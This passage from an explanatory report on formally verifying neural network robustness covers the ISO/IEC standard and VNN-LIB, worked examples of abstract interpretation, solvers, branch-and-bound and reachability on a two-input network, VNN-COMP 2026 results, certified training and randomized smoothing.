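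Roy and colleagues list four weaknesses of version 1.0: it has no formal syntax, covers only one network with one input and one output, doesn't specify number types, and doesn't precisely define what a query means. As a result, tools have adopted incompatible variants. Global robustness was particularly awkward to express because it involves two runs of the network. Users had to merge two copies of the network into one file, which was not the file they would deploy.

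Version 2.0 addresses all four. Daggitt, one of its developers, announced it on 14 December 2025 in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*. A query can now declare the same network twice and mark the copies as equal, so the tool can reuse results from one copy for the other. The transition is still under way. The tutorial programme of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, lists both versions.

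ONNX itself still has no formal definition of what its operations compute. A working group formed in 2024 to define a subset, but Roy and colleagues report no release date as of 2026. They stress that users should record the versions of both formats, which users sometimes fail to do.

### The specification problem

Property 3 can be written down because an engineer can express "directly ahead" as a range of angles, but nobody can express "a pedestrian" as a range of pixel values. Bollig points out that it is extremely hard to specify when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could do so would probably no longer need the network. ISO/IEC also acknowledge that meaningful input values are harder to define when the individual features have no meaning of their own, and they refer to verifying robustness through "proxy specifications".

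The usual proxy is a pixel radius, a limit on how much each pixel may change. Alberti and colleagues say the field focuses on local robustness because it remains well defined for images and text, where fully describing correct behaviour is often impractical or impossible. But a small radius excludes many harmless changes, such as a slight rotation, and a larger one can include changes that matter. Suppose that at dusk a pedestrian in a grey coat differs from the wall behind by at most 8 units of brightness in every pixel. A radius of 8 then includes the picture with the pedestrian erased, so a network can pass only if it gives both pictures the same label, which would be a dangerous fault.

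The domain is also hard to define. A specification should cover the inputs that the network will really meet, but according to Cordeiro and colleagues, this set usually has no precise mathematical definition. The common substitute is a set of small regions around the training examples, so a pedestrian in a wheelchair falls outside the specification if the data contain no similar picture.

One response has been to develop better languages for writing properties. Alberti and colleagues' CAISAR platform lets users write a property once, apply it to a whole dataset and send it to nine tools. It can also express properties of several networks, such as that a second network's output stays within 0.125 of the first's. Vehicle, another language, can link a proof about the network to a proof about the larger system.

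Both languages address what researchers call the embedding gap, the difference between the quantities engineers use and the numbers the network receives. An engineer may specify a distance in metres while the network receives a rescaled value. If the conversion is wrong, the tool proves a different property from the one intended. The languages make specifications shorter and less error-prone, but they still do not define what counts as a pedestrian.

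Other researchers try to define properties by what an image means. In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), one of the safety properties is that the controller always predicts a right turn if the image indicates one. The paper makes this checkable by applying the property to a defined region of inputs to a combined network. The proof covers that region, but data are needed to assess whether the region contains every real picture of a right turn.

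A third approach is to specify the behaviour of the whole vehicle and describe its vision statistically. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) divides a task into scenarios with different environmental conditions. For each, it builds a compact model of how well the vision network performs on a matching dataset, and then bounds the probability that the whole system fails. Its case studies are a simulated racing car and a system that guides aircraft on taxiways. The dataset supplies examples of taxiway lines, so nobody has to define one in pixels.

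Here too, the weakness is that the model may not match the real system. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) argues that such work does not, and often cannot, prove that its model of a real object detector errs on the side of caution. If the model is too optimistic, an unsafe system can pass verification. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) addresses this problem by adding a check against the environment where the system will operate, and its guarantee is itself probabilistic.

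These replies weaken the objection but don't remove it. They replace the missing formula for "a pedestrian" with a set of examples, so the proof is only as good as that set. For a controller with a few physical inputs, an assessor can reasonably expect a specification in the engineers' own terms. For a camera, the assessor should ask which pictures define the property, who labelled them, and which kinds of pedestrian are missing.

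## How do formal methods prove or refute a property?

In the introduction to Part 2, ISO/IEC describe the classical use of formal methods in three steps. The analyst defines the system in a model that precisely captures all its possible behaviours, states the requirement mathematically, and applies a formal method to check whether the model meets the requirement. The outcome is a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

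Clause 6.2 names five families of methods: solvers, abstract interpretation, reachability analysis in deterministic environments, reachability analysis in non-deterministic environments, and model checking. The public samples of Part 2 and its 2022 draft show only the clause's headings. According to the ISO/IEC contents list, all five subclauses begin on pages 13 and 14, so each can be only a few paragraphs long and is unlikely to set out an algorithm in detail. The explanations here are the usual ones in the field, not the wording of the standard.

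### A network small enough to check by hand

The following network has two inputs, two hidden elements and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
y = h₁ − h₂

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose y is the score for "car" minus the score for "airplane", so the label is "car" when y is positive. For the sample input (1, 0.6), h₁ is 1.6, h₂ is 0.4 and y is 1.2.

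These formulas define the model. Its output must satisfy y > 0 for every input within a radius ε of the sample. For ε = 0.4, x₁ can range from 0.6 to 1.4 and x₂ from 0.2 to 1.0.

Random testing is a poor way to settle such a question. At a radius of 0.61, only 0.8% of the permitted inputs violate the requirement, so a hundred random tests find no violation about 44% of the time. Testing every input is impractical even for ISO/IEC's example of whether changing any one pixel changes a classifier's label. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels has about 168 billion such variants (10,000 pixels with 256³ colours each). A formal method can handle all the colours of one pixel as a single set, which leaves 10,000 queries, one for each pixel.

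### Abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation runs a network on a whole set of inputs at once. It describes the set by a simple shape and replaces each operation in the network with an operation on shapes whose output shape contains every true result. The simplest shape is an interval for each value. For ε = 0.4, the calculation follows.

1. x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.8 and 2.4, and so does h₁.
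2. x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.4 and 1.2, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1.2.
3. y is therefore at least 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4.

The bound is negative, so the result is inconclusive. It is not a counterexample, because no permitted input produces −0.4. h₁ falls to 0.8 only if x₁ is 0.6, and h₂ rises to 1.2 only if x₁ is 1.4, so the two cannot occur together. Interval arithmetic combines them because it treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, although both depend on x₁.

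A linear relaxation keeps track of this dependence by bounding each element with a formula in the inputs. Since x₁ + x₂ is always positive here, h₁ is simply x₁ + x₂. The graph of h₂ has a kink where x₁ − x₂ is zero, but a straight line drawn between its two end points never falls below it:

h₂ ≤ 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.3.

Substituting this line for h₂ gives

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.75(x₁ − x₂) − 0.3 = 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.3.

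The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.2, where it equals 0.2. This is positive, so the property is proved.

Both calculations are sound, meaning they never prove a false property, because the true minimum can't be lower than the bound. Neither is complete, since interval arithmetic has just failed to decide a true property, and the linear relaxation fails in the same way at larger radii. For piecewise linear networks, ISO/IEC mention Fast-Lin and CROWN, which compute linear bounds of this kind layer by layer. The bounds tend to loosen in deeper networks, because every ReLU whose input could be positive or negative adds error.

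The advantage of interval arithmetic and linear relaxation is speed. Interval arithmetic takes little more computation than running the network a few times. Linear relaxation takes more, but it still avoids examining separate cases.

### Solvers

A solver treats the network and the negated property as one set of constraints and searches for a counterexample, as the VNN-LIB format expects.

A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) handles formulas that combine arithmetic with "and", "or" and "not". This suits ReLU, which has two cases. If z is its input and h its output, then

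(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z < 0 and h = 0).

Two ReLUs give four combinations of cases. At a radius of 0.4, x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.8, which rules out two of them. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then y = 2x₂, which is at least 0.4 because x₂ is at least 0.2. If x₁ < x₂, then y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.8. A violation would require y ≤ 0, so the constraints have no solution and the property holds.

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) represents the same choice with a variable a that can only be 0 or 1. For h₂ at this radius, the constraints are

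h₂ ≥ 0,
h₂ ≥ x₁ − x₂,
h₂ ≤ 1.2a,
h₂ ≤ x₁ − x₂ + 0.4(1 − a).

Setting a to 1 forces h₂ to equal x₁ − x₂, and setting it to 0 forces h₂ to equal 0. The numbers 1.2 and 0.4 come from the interval calculation, so the faster method supplies input for the slower one. The solver minimises y and returns the exact minimum, 0.4. If a could also take fractional values, the minimum would be 0.2, because the constraints would then be exactly those of the linear relaxation.

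For piecewise linear networks, whose graphs consist of flat pieces, both kinds of solver are sound and complete in exact arithmetic, though rounding errors and software faults can undermine a proof in practice. The difficulty is the number of cases, since thirty ReLUs whose inputs could be positive or negative have more than a billion combinations of signs. Solvers can usually rule out most of these early, but they are not guaranteed to.

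The type of network therefore affects the choice of solver. For binarized networks, whose activations take only two values, ISO/IEC describe turning the entire network into a Boolean formula whose solutions are exactly the network's valid input-output pairs. A Boolean satisfiability solver can then check the formula. Networks with smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid, can't be divided into finitely many linear pieces, so the MILP encoding is not exact for them.

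Part 2 states that most current networks are piecewise linear, which was already doubtful in 2023. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, have a self-attention step that multiplies values that all depend on the input, so they are not piecewise linear. ISO/IEC call this step the hardest part of a transformer to verify. The method they cite breaks each layer into linear transformations, non-linear functions of a single value, and the operations in self-attention.

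### Branch-and-bound

Relaxation is fast but may not reach a decision, and examining every case, which would reach one, may take too long. Branch-and-bound combines the two methods. Today's leading verification tools use it, including α,β-CROWN, which was developed from CROWN. The procedure starts with the whole set of permitted inputs.

1. Compute a lower bound for y by relaxation. If it is positive, this part of the set is proved.
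2. If it isn't, search the part for a counterexample, usually with a fast attack algorithm. Stop if one turns up.
3. Otherwise split the part in two and treat each half in the same way.

At a radius of 0.5, the relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.1 on y, which neither proves nor refutes the property. The tool then splits the input region into two parts by the sign of x₁ − x₂. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, y equals 2x₂ and is at least 0.2. Where x₁ < x₂, y equals x₁ + x₂ and is at least 0.6. These bounds prove the property in both parts, and so for the whole region.

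At a radius of 0.7, the same split produces a counterexample. In the part where x₁ ≥ x₂, the minimum of 2x₂ is −0.2, which the point (1, −0.1) reaches. At that point, h₁ is 0.9, h₂ is 1.1 and y is −0.2, so the label changes to "airplane". A counterexample is the easiest outcome to check, because anyone can run the network on it without trusting the tool that found it.

Branch-and-bound is complete for ReLU networks. They contain finitely many ReLUs, and once the tool has fixed the sign of each one's input, the network is linear in every remaining part and linear programming finds the exact minimum. In practice, analysts set a time limit, so even a complete method can return "inconclusive". A good relaxation makes this less likely by settling many parts without further splits.

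A tool can also split the input ranges instead of the ReLUs. At a radius of 0.4, cutting the range of x₁ into four equal pieces is enough, because plain interval arithmetic then gives a lower bound of 0.2 in each piece. At a radius of 0.59, it takes 60 pieces, whereas splitting on the ReLU still takes two. Splitting inputs works well for a controller with few inputs, such as the five measurements of ACAS Xu, but not for a picture, where halving each of 30,000 colour ranges once would create 2³⁰⁰⁰⁰ pieces.

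### The maximum stable space

The maximum stable space, which the 2020 trustworthiness report mentions only briefly, can now be calculated for the small network. The table gives each method's lower bound for y at radii between 0.2 and 0.8.

| Method | Lower bound for y | Bound at ε = 0.4 | Proves every radius below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 1.2 − 4ε | −0.4 | 0.30 |
| Linear relaxation | 1.4 − 3ε | 0.2 | 0.467 |
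| Splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂ | 1.2 − 2ε | 0.4 | 0.60 |

All three rows describe the same network, whose true limit is 0.60. At that radius x₂ can be 0, which makes y equal to 0. The smaller figures are due to looser methods. A radius that a sound but incomplete method proves is therefore only a lower bound on the true limit, while any counterexample gives an upper bound. From the linear relaxation and the counterexample at 0.7, an assessor knows that the true limit lies between 0.467 and 0.7, and can decide whether a more precise answer is worth the extra effort. If the requirement is only a radius of 0.25, interval arithmetic is enough.

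This also matters when comparing networks. Part 2 requires the same task, domain and objective, but not the same method. Two suppliers could meet all three conditions and still report different figures for this network, one 0.29 and the other 0.59. A buyer should ask both suppliers to use the same tool, settings and time limit.

Part 1 lists three ways to prove a maximum stable space property: solvers, optimisation techniques and abstract interpretation. Optimisation can find the limit directly. The analyst makes ε a variable and finds the smallest value at which y can be 0 or less, which is 0.60 here.

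A radius doesn't describe the whole stable space, however. In the small network, y is positive whenever both inputs are positive, no matter how large they are, so the stable space has no upper end. The radius of 0.60 is only the distance from the sample to the nearest failure, which lies in the direction of a smaller x₂. If x₂ measures something that can't fall to zero in use, this failure is irrelevant and 0.60 understates the network's stability. An assessor can avoid this by giving each input its own range.

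In its proposal for Part 2, ISO/IEC noted that every formal technique has advantages and drawbacks, and that engineers should ask which one suits the property they need. Solvers, abstract interpretation and branch-and-bound all check properties of a single output, so verifying a controller that acts repeatedly requires additional methods.

### Reachability analysis

Suppose that the same network controls a robot approaching a wall. Now x₂ is the distance to the wall in metres, x₁ is a fixed speed setting, and the robot moves forward by a quarter of y in each step:

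next distance = x₂ − y/4.

From (1, 0.6), the robot moves 0.3 metres, which is half the distance. The failure states are those with a distance of 0 or less.

In a deterministic environment, reachability analysis computes the set of all states the robot can be in after one step, then uses this set as the starting point for the next step. If none of the sets contains a failure state, the robot is safe for the number of steps computed.

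As before, x₁ starts between 0.6 and 1.4 and the distance starts between 0.2 and 1.0. Interval arithmetic gives a y between −0.4 and 2.4, so the next distance lies between −0.4 and 1.1. This range includes a collision, which is a false alarm because it combines the shortest distance, 0.2, with a step that the network never takes when the distance is that short. An exact analysis, which splits on the sign of x₁ − x₂, gives a distance between 0.1 and 0.6 after one step and between 0.05 and 0.3 after two.

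Looseness is a greater problem here than for a single output, because each step starts from a set that may already be too large, and errors can build up. Reachability analysis is sound if each computed set contains all the states the model can reach. It is complete only in favourable cases, such as a ReLU network in a linear environment over a fixed number of steps. When the environment's equations are nonlinear, as they are for a turning aircraft, tools generally have to approximate.

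ISO/IEC note that formal methods can also determine the initial states from which a network satisfies the criterion, so the developer does not have to specify them in advance. For the robot, these include every state in which the speed setting and the distance are both positive.

In a non-deterministic environment, the same action can have different consequences. Suppose that in any step the robot has a 1% chance of sliding twice as far as intended. From (1, 0.6), a double step covers the whole distance and ends at the wall. An analysis of the worst case simply reports that a collision is possible, so the probability is more informative. If Pₖ is the probability of a collision within k steps, then

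Pₖ = 0.01 + 0.99 · Pₖ₋₁, with P₀ = 0.

The probability of failure is 1% after one step, about 3% after three and 63% after a hundred, so it has no meaning unless the report also gives the number of steps.

For most systems, the probability varies from state to state and there are too many states to list. A tool can divide them into cells and use the worst value in each. This gives an upper bound on the probability of failure, which is sound with respect to the model but may be too pessimistic. The bound also depends entirely on the 1% figure, which somebody has to measure.

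### Model checking

Model checking explores every state of a finite model to see whether a requirement always holds. The requirement can refer to the order of events, for example that a warning always comes before an emergency stop. The robot that never slides can have four states:

| State | Distance to the wall | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Far | More than 0.6 m, up to 1 m | Middle |
| Middle | More than 0.3 m, up to 0.6 m | Near |
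| Near | More than 0 m, up to 0.3 m | Near |
| Collision | 0 m or less | (none) |

A solver can prove from the network's formulas that the entries in the last column hold for any speed setting between 0.6 and 1.4. The model checker then follows the arrows from every starting state. No path leads to "Collision", so the robot never hits the wall, however many steps it takes. Computing the reachable sets one step at a time would have covered only a fixed number of steps.

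For a finite model, this search is sound and complete, though the number of states can grow very quickly when a system has several parts. A proof about the model also holds for the real network if the model includes every transition that the network can cause. A coarse model may include transitions that never happen and so produce false alarms.

A recurrent network processes a sequence item by item and keeps an internal state. Part 2 suggests treating such a network as a machine with infinitely many states, training a finite automaton (a "shadow model") to approximate it, and model-checking the automaton. But an approximation does not satisfy the standard's own first step, which is to build a model that captures all possible behaviours. If the robot can slide, but the automaton was trained only on runs in which it didn't, the transition to "Collision" is missing and the check succeeds. An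 analyst can still test a counterexample from the shadow model by replaying it on the real network, but a proof needs separate evidence that the automaton leaves nothing out. For recurrent networks that classify images, audio or motion data, abstract interpretation is the safer of the two methods Part 2 mentions.

The published standard defines model checking as a "formal expression of a theory", which describes an object, but model checking is a procedure. In the 2022 draft, this was the definition of "model" as used in model checking, so it probably ended up under the wrong term during editing.

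### Formal methods during the life cycle

Clause 7 of Part 2 assigns formal checks to the stages of an AI system's life cycle. It is about six pages long, and again only its headings are public. ISO/IEC list them as follows.

| Stage | Checks named in the contents list |
|---|---|
| Design and development | Identifying the recognized features; checking separability |
| Verification and validation | Covering parts of the input domain; measuring perturbation impact |
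| Deployment | (no subdivision) |
| Operation and monitoring | Robustness on a domain of operation; changes in robustness |

The headings don't reveal what a developer must do, but the two-input classifier can illustrate what such checks could involve.

Identifying the recognized features presumably means finding which inputs the network relies on. Within a radius of 0.2 around (1, 0.6), y equals 2x₂, so x₁ has no influence. A developer who expected x₁ to matter there learns during design that the network relies only on x₂.

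Separability most likely concerns how well the network keeps its classes apart. The network correctly labels a second sample, (1, −0.4), as "airplane". The two samples are 1 unit apart, so the best possible boundary would leave each a stable radius of about 0.5. The actual boundary leaves 0.6 for the car and 0.4 for the airplane. If the requirement is a radius of 0.45, the car passes and the airplane fails. More training could shift the boundary.

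For verification and validation, the developer needs to know how much of the domain the proofs cover. If both inputs can range from 0 to 2, the proved square with a radius of 0.4 covers 16% of the domain. A proof for every x₂ from 0.1 upwards covers 95%. Such shares shrink rapidly as inputs are added. A region that spans 40% of the range of each input covers 16% of a domain with two inputs, but only about 0.01% with ten. The share of the volume also doesn't measure how many of the inputs met in use fall inside the proved region, so the developer needs data for that. In the draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC accordingly describe formal methods as suited to local variations and statistical methods as a way to explore more widely.

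Proving that a property holds under each of two perturbations separately doesn't prove that it holds under both together. Starting from (1, 0.6), the label stays "car" if x₁ alone falls by 1.3 or if x₂ alone falls by 0.4. If both fall, the input is (−0.3, 0.2), y is 0 and the property fails. To deal with the same problem in statistical testing, ISO/IEC require in the draft of Part 3 an evaluation of each perturbation separately, whenever possible, and of meaningful combinations.

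A proof about a network with fixed weights remains valid in operation, but the inputs may drift out of the region it covers. Checking whether an input lies within the proved ranges takes only a few comparisons, so a system could check continuously and raise an alarm when too many inputs fall outside. For networks that no longer learn, the draft of Part 3 requires the organisation to check for the same problem by regularly collecting a dataset that represents current use and testing the network on it against the original thresholds, more often where the risk is higher.

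If the network keeps learning, every update changes the model, and the old proof no longer applies. Suppose an update changes h₂ to ReLU(1.5(x₁ − x₂)). The sample still gets the label "car", with a lead of 1.0. But the property that held at a radius of 0.4 is now false, because y is −0.2 at (1.4, 0.2). Repeating the test on the original sample would not reveal this, so the developer has to run the proof again after each update.

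## How large a network can be verified today?

In the introduction to Part 2, ISO/IEC concede that formal methods can have problems of scale, but state that they apply to all types of neural networks. This is largely right if "applicable" means that someone can set up the calculation, since one tool, α,β-CROWN, accepts convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformers. But an assessor needs an answer within a reasonable time, and a network's size is a poor guide to whether a tool will give one. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, mostly weights). For two transformers with around 70,000 parameters each, it left more than a third of the properties undecided.

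### Why exact verification is hard

A complete method has to decide every case, and Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) credit the result to them and to Sälzer and Lange (2021). A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, here a counterexample, is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would give fast methods for all of them.

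The reason is that a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose the puzzle is a list of conditions such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", and the task is to find values of true and false that satisfy all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, two building blocks are enough:

ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂) is 1 if the values break this condition and 0 if they satisfy it. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 if x is 0 or 1, and positive if x lies in between.

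The network adds up the outputs of the first kind of block over all conditions and those of the second kind over all inputs. The puzzle has a solution if and only if some set of inputs between 0 and 1 makes both sums zero, so a tool that proves no such set exists also proves that the puzzle is unsolvable.

In the worst case, each ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative doubles the number of cases a tool must check. At 1,000 cases a second, 20 such ReLUs would take about 17 minutes and 40 would take 35 years. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more ReLUs in the same time.

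Real problems are often much easier than the worst case. One VNN-COMP benchmark consists of 100 encoded puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them with an average limit of 100 seconds each. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out verifying any particular network, but it does mean that nobody can promise an answer by a fixed date from the network's size alone. The number of undecided ReLUs also depends on the radius, how many inputs may change and how the developer trained the network.

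### Results of the 2026 competition

The organisers of VNN-COMP run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Most teams chose one with 32 virtual processors and a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit set by the benchmark's proposer. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a timeout earns none.

Thirteen tools entered the competition in 2026, and the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. The year before, eight teams took part and there were 16 regular benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The benchmarks change from year to year, so the totals do not measure progress. The table shows the four leading tools and SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline.

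| Tool | Lead institution | Instances solved | Share | Of which proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | University of Illinois | 3,164 | 94% | 1,982 |
| Vibecheck | Stony Brook University | 3,108 | 92% | 1,947 |
| PyRAT | CEA-List, France | 2,679 | 79% | 1,586 |
| NeuralSAT | George Mason University | 2,637 | 78% | 1,639 |
| SuperSimple | RWTH Aachen University | 1,551 | 46% | 544 |

The runner-up is the newest of the four. Its developers created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant.

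The 94% figure calls for some caution because almost a third of the instances come from one benchmark of small sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. Without that benchmark, the share for α,β-CROWN is 91%. The entrants also vote on which benchmarks belong in the regular track. On the other hand, some proposers removed the easy instances beforehand. The results for individual benchmarks are therefore more informative than the overall share.

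| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a small drone's controller | 275 | 6 | 27 s on average | 80 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| Randomly generated lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 10 min on average | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| VGGNet16, photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
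| TinyImageNet, small photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 177 of 200 | 110 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100, very small photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 | 119 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 | 70 of 200 |

The smallest network in the table was among the hardest for most tools. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of its properties, and PyRAT's eight answers were all counterexamples. By contrast, networks with up to 67 million parameters were manageable because they have only two inputs, so a tool can split the input ranges. The perfect result on VGGNet16 covers only 18 instances, and in some of them just one pixel could change.

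The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, failed to solve 209 instances, 199 of which came from six image-classification benchmarks. When it succeeded on TinyImageNet, it usually took about one second to find a counterexample and 20 to 40 seconds to complete a proof. An assessor can therefore often show quickly that a network is not robust, even where proving robustness takes much longer.

For binarized networks, Part 2 describes an exact translation into a Boolean formula. The competition includes three such networks that recognise traffic signs, with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters. No tool proved any of the 45 instances, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36, so the property could hold in at most nine. The results reflect the fragility of these networks more than the limits of the tools, but they provide no evidence that the exact translation works at this size.

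ISO/IEC states that most current networks are piecewise linear, which describes this competition better than it describes the networks in use. About two-thirds of the regular benchmarks contain only piecewise linear networks. For the drone benchmark, the proposers replaced the equations of flight with a small ReLU network to avoid any other non-linearity. Good results on such benchmarks don't carry over to a product with a different architecture.

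### Transformers

The transformers in the competition are much simpler than those in ordinary use. They have two or three layers and three attention heads (the units that relate parts of a picture to one another), and their designers replaced the usual normalisation step with one that is easier to verify. The two networks correctly classify about 60% and 62% of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour pictures in ten classes. The radius is 1/255, or one unit on the 0-to-255 colour scale.

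The proposers also removed almost every picture for which an attack found a counterexample, and every picture that an older method could easily verify. The remaining properties are probably true but difficult to prove. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200, Vibecheck 111 and PyRAT 70.

ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200. This would be a remarkable advance, but the benchmark is badly suited to confirming it, because a faulty tool that always answered "proved" would get the same score. Ladner and colleagues pass on the proposers' warning that the set may not reveal unsound tools. The organisers marked ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Its transformer results may still be correct, but they need independent checking. Until then, 123 of 200 is the safer figure.

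Transformers are easier to verify when few inputs vary. In another benchmark, an image generator feeds its picture to a network that estimates the distance to a vehicle in it. Some of these combined networks contain transformers, and the largest has 68 million parameters, but only five inputs control the picture. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved 20 of the 21 instances.

### Certified accuracy

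Most VNN-COMP benchmarks contain selected instances, so they don't show what share of ordinary pictures a tool can certify. An assessor instead needs certified accuracy, which is the share of all test pictures that the network classifies correctly and a tool proves stable. Kaulen measured it for six networks that he describes as state of the art, using α,β-CROWN with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 pictures. The networks come in pairs, each made up of a seven-layer convolutional network and a wider version of it. The results, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce, are rounded here.

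| Pictures and radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 84% | 66% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85% | 60% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57% | 35% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 58% | 35% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41% | 28% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 42% | 28% | 4.0% |

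Networks trained only for accuracy have exceeded 95% on CIFAR-10 for years. Even at a radius of two colour units, which a person would hardly notice, training for provable robustness lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures by more than ten percentage points and still leaves a third of the pictures without a guarantee. At eight units, the network misclassifies more than four in ten unaltered pictures.

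The first two rows also show how a tool's limits affect certified accuracy. The wide network has the lower figure, 60% against 66%, but α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 14% of its pictures. If all of those are stable, the true share is almost 75%, compared with at most 73% for the standard network. These results therefore don't show which network is more robust. A report on certified accuracy should state the time limit and the share of timeouts as well as the radius.

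Allowing more time per attempt would take a lot of computation. Across the six networks, 2,994 attempts reached the time limit without an answer, using nearly 35 days of computing time in total.

### Training a network so that it can be verified

Ordinary training reduces a network's errors on the training pictures. In adversarial training, the developer searches for a way to alter each picture so that the network does badly on it, then trains the network on the altered picture. This makes attacks less successful, but it doesn't prove that the network is robust, because the search can miss the worst alteration. Certified training instead computes an upper bound on the worst error within the radius and adjusts the weights to reduce that bound.

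The two-input network from the earlier examples can illustrate the effect. At the sample (1, 0.6) its lead for "car" was 1.2, but for a radius of 0.4 interval arithmetic could only guarantee a lead of −0.4. Consider a simpler network:

y = ReLU(2x₂)

The simpler network has the same lead at the sample, and interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, now proves the property by guaranteeing a lead of 0.4 within the radius. Certified training tends to produce networks with tight bounds like this one. But the simpler network does not use x₁. At (−1, 0.6), the original has a lead of 0 and no longer outputs "car", while the simpler one still does. If that input comes from a picture of an airplane, making the network easier to verify has introduced an error.

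The six networks in the table come from a method called MTL-IBP, which combines the last two kinds of training:

loss = α · (bound on the worst error) + (1 − α) · (error found by an attack)

Here α is a weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the α in α,β-CROWN. A larger α puts more emphasis on provable stability and usually lowers ordinary accuracy. The bound comes from interval arithmetic, which is looser than other relaxations, but the training methods that use it currently give the best results.

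Developers can trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy and vice versa, so a single pair of figures is weak evidence of how good a training method is. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos searched automatically for the best achievable combinations of the two. They found that many published settings were poorly tuned and that recent progress was smaller than claimed, especially at larger radii. MTL-IBP tended to give stronger guarantees, while a rival method, SABR, generally did better where ordinary accuracy was high. Developers should choose between them based on what their application needs, and suppliers who advertise a network's certified accuracy should also give its ordinary accuracy.

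### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids the problem of size by giving up certainty. The assessor runs the network on many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common classification, without analysing the network's internal structure. The usual procedure, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, has five steps.

1. Choose a noise level σ. To make a noisy copy, add to each input value an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
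2. Classify a small batch of copies and take the most frequent label, say "car", as the candidate.
3. Classify a larger, fresh batch and count the votes for the candidate. Suppose 9,930 of 10,000 copies receive the label "car".
4. Compute a lower bound p on the true probability that a noisy copy receives this label. For this count, the standard calculation gives p ≈ 0.99 with 99.9% confidence.
5. If p is above one half, compute the radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

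With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. "Car" remains the majority label for every change to the picture smaller than this.

The formula follows from a worst case. Changing the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by some distance r. "Car" loses most votes if the network gives that label to everything on one side of a flat boundary and the cloud moves straight towards the other side. Before the move, a share p of the cloud lies on the "car" side, so the boundary is σ · Φ⁻¹(p) away from the centre. After the move, the share is

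Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

Suppose a network assigns an input to one class with probability p when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added. If the input is then shifted by a distance r, the probability of that class stays above one half, even in the worst case, as long as r is smaller than σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. This radius holds for every network with the same p, whatever its architecture.

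This calculation uses Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the radius is not directly comparable with those in the table above. For a 100-by-100 colour picture with values scaled to between 0 and 1, a radius of 1.16 allows one value to change across its full range. If all 30,000 values change by the same amount, each can move by about 0.0067, or 1.7 units on the scale from 0 to 255.

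The method also has drawbacks. Noise with σ = 0.5 is half the full range from dark to bright, so a developer normally has to train the network on noisy pictures, which lowers its ordinary accuracy. Using more copies increases the radius only a little, from 1.6 if all of 10,000 copies receive the same label to 1.9 if all of 100,000 do. Each picture also needs thousands of runs, although this is feasible for many networks that are far too large for α,β-CROWN.

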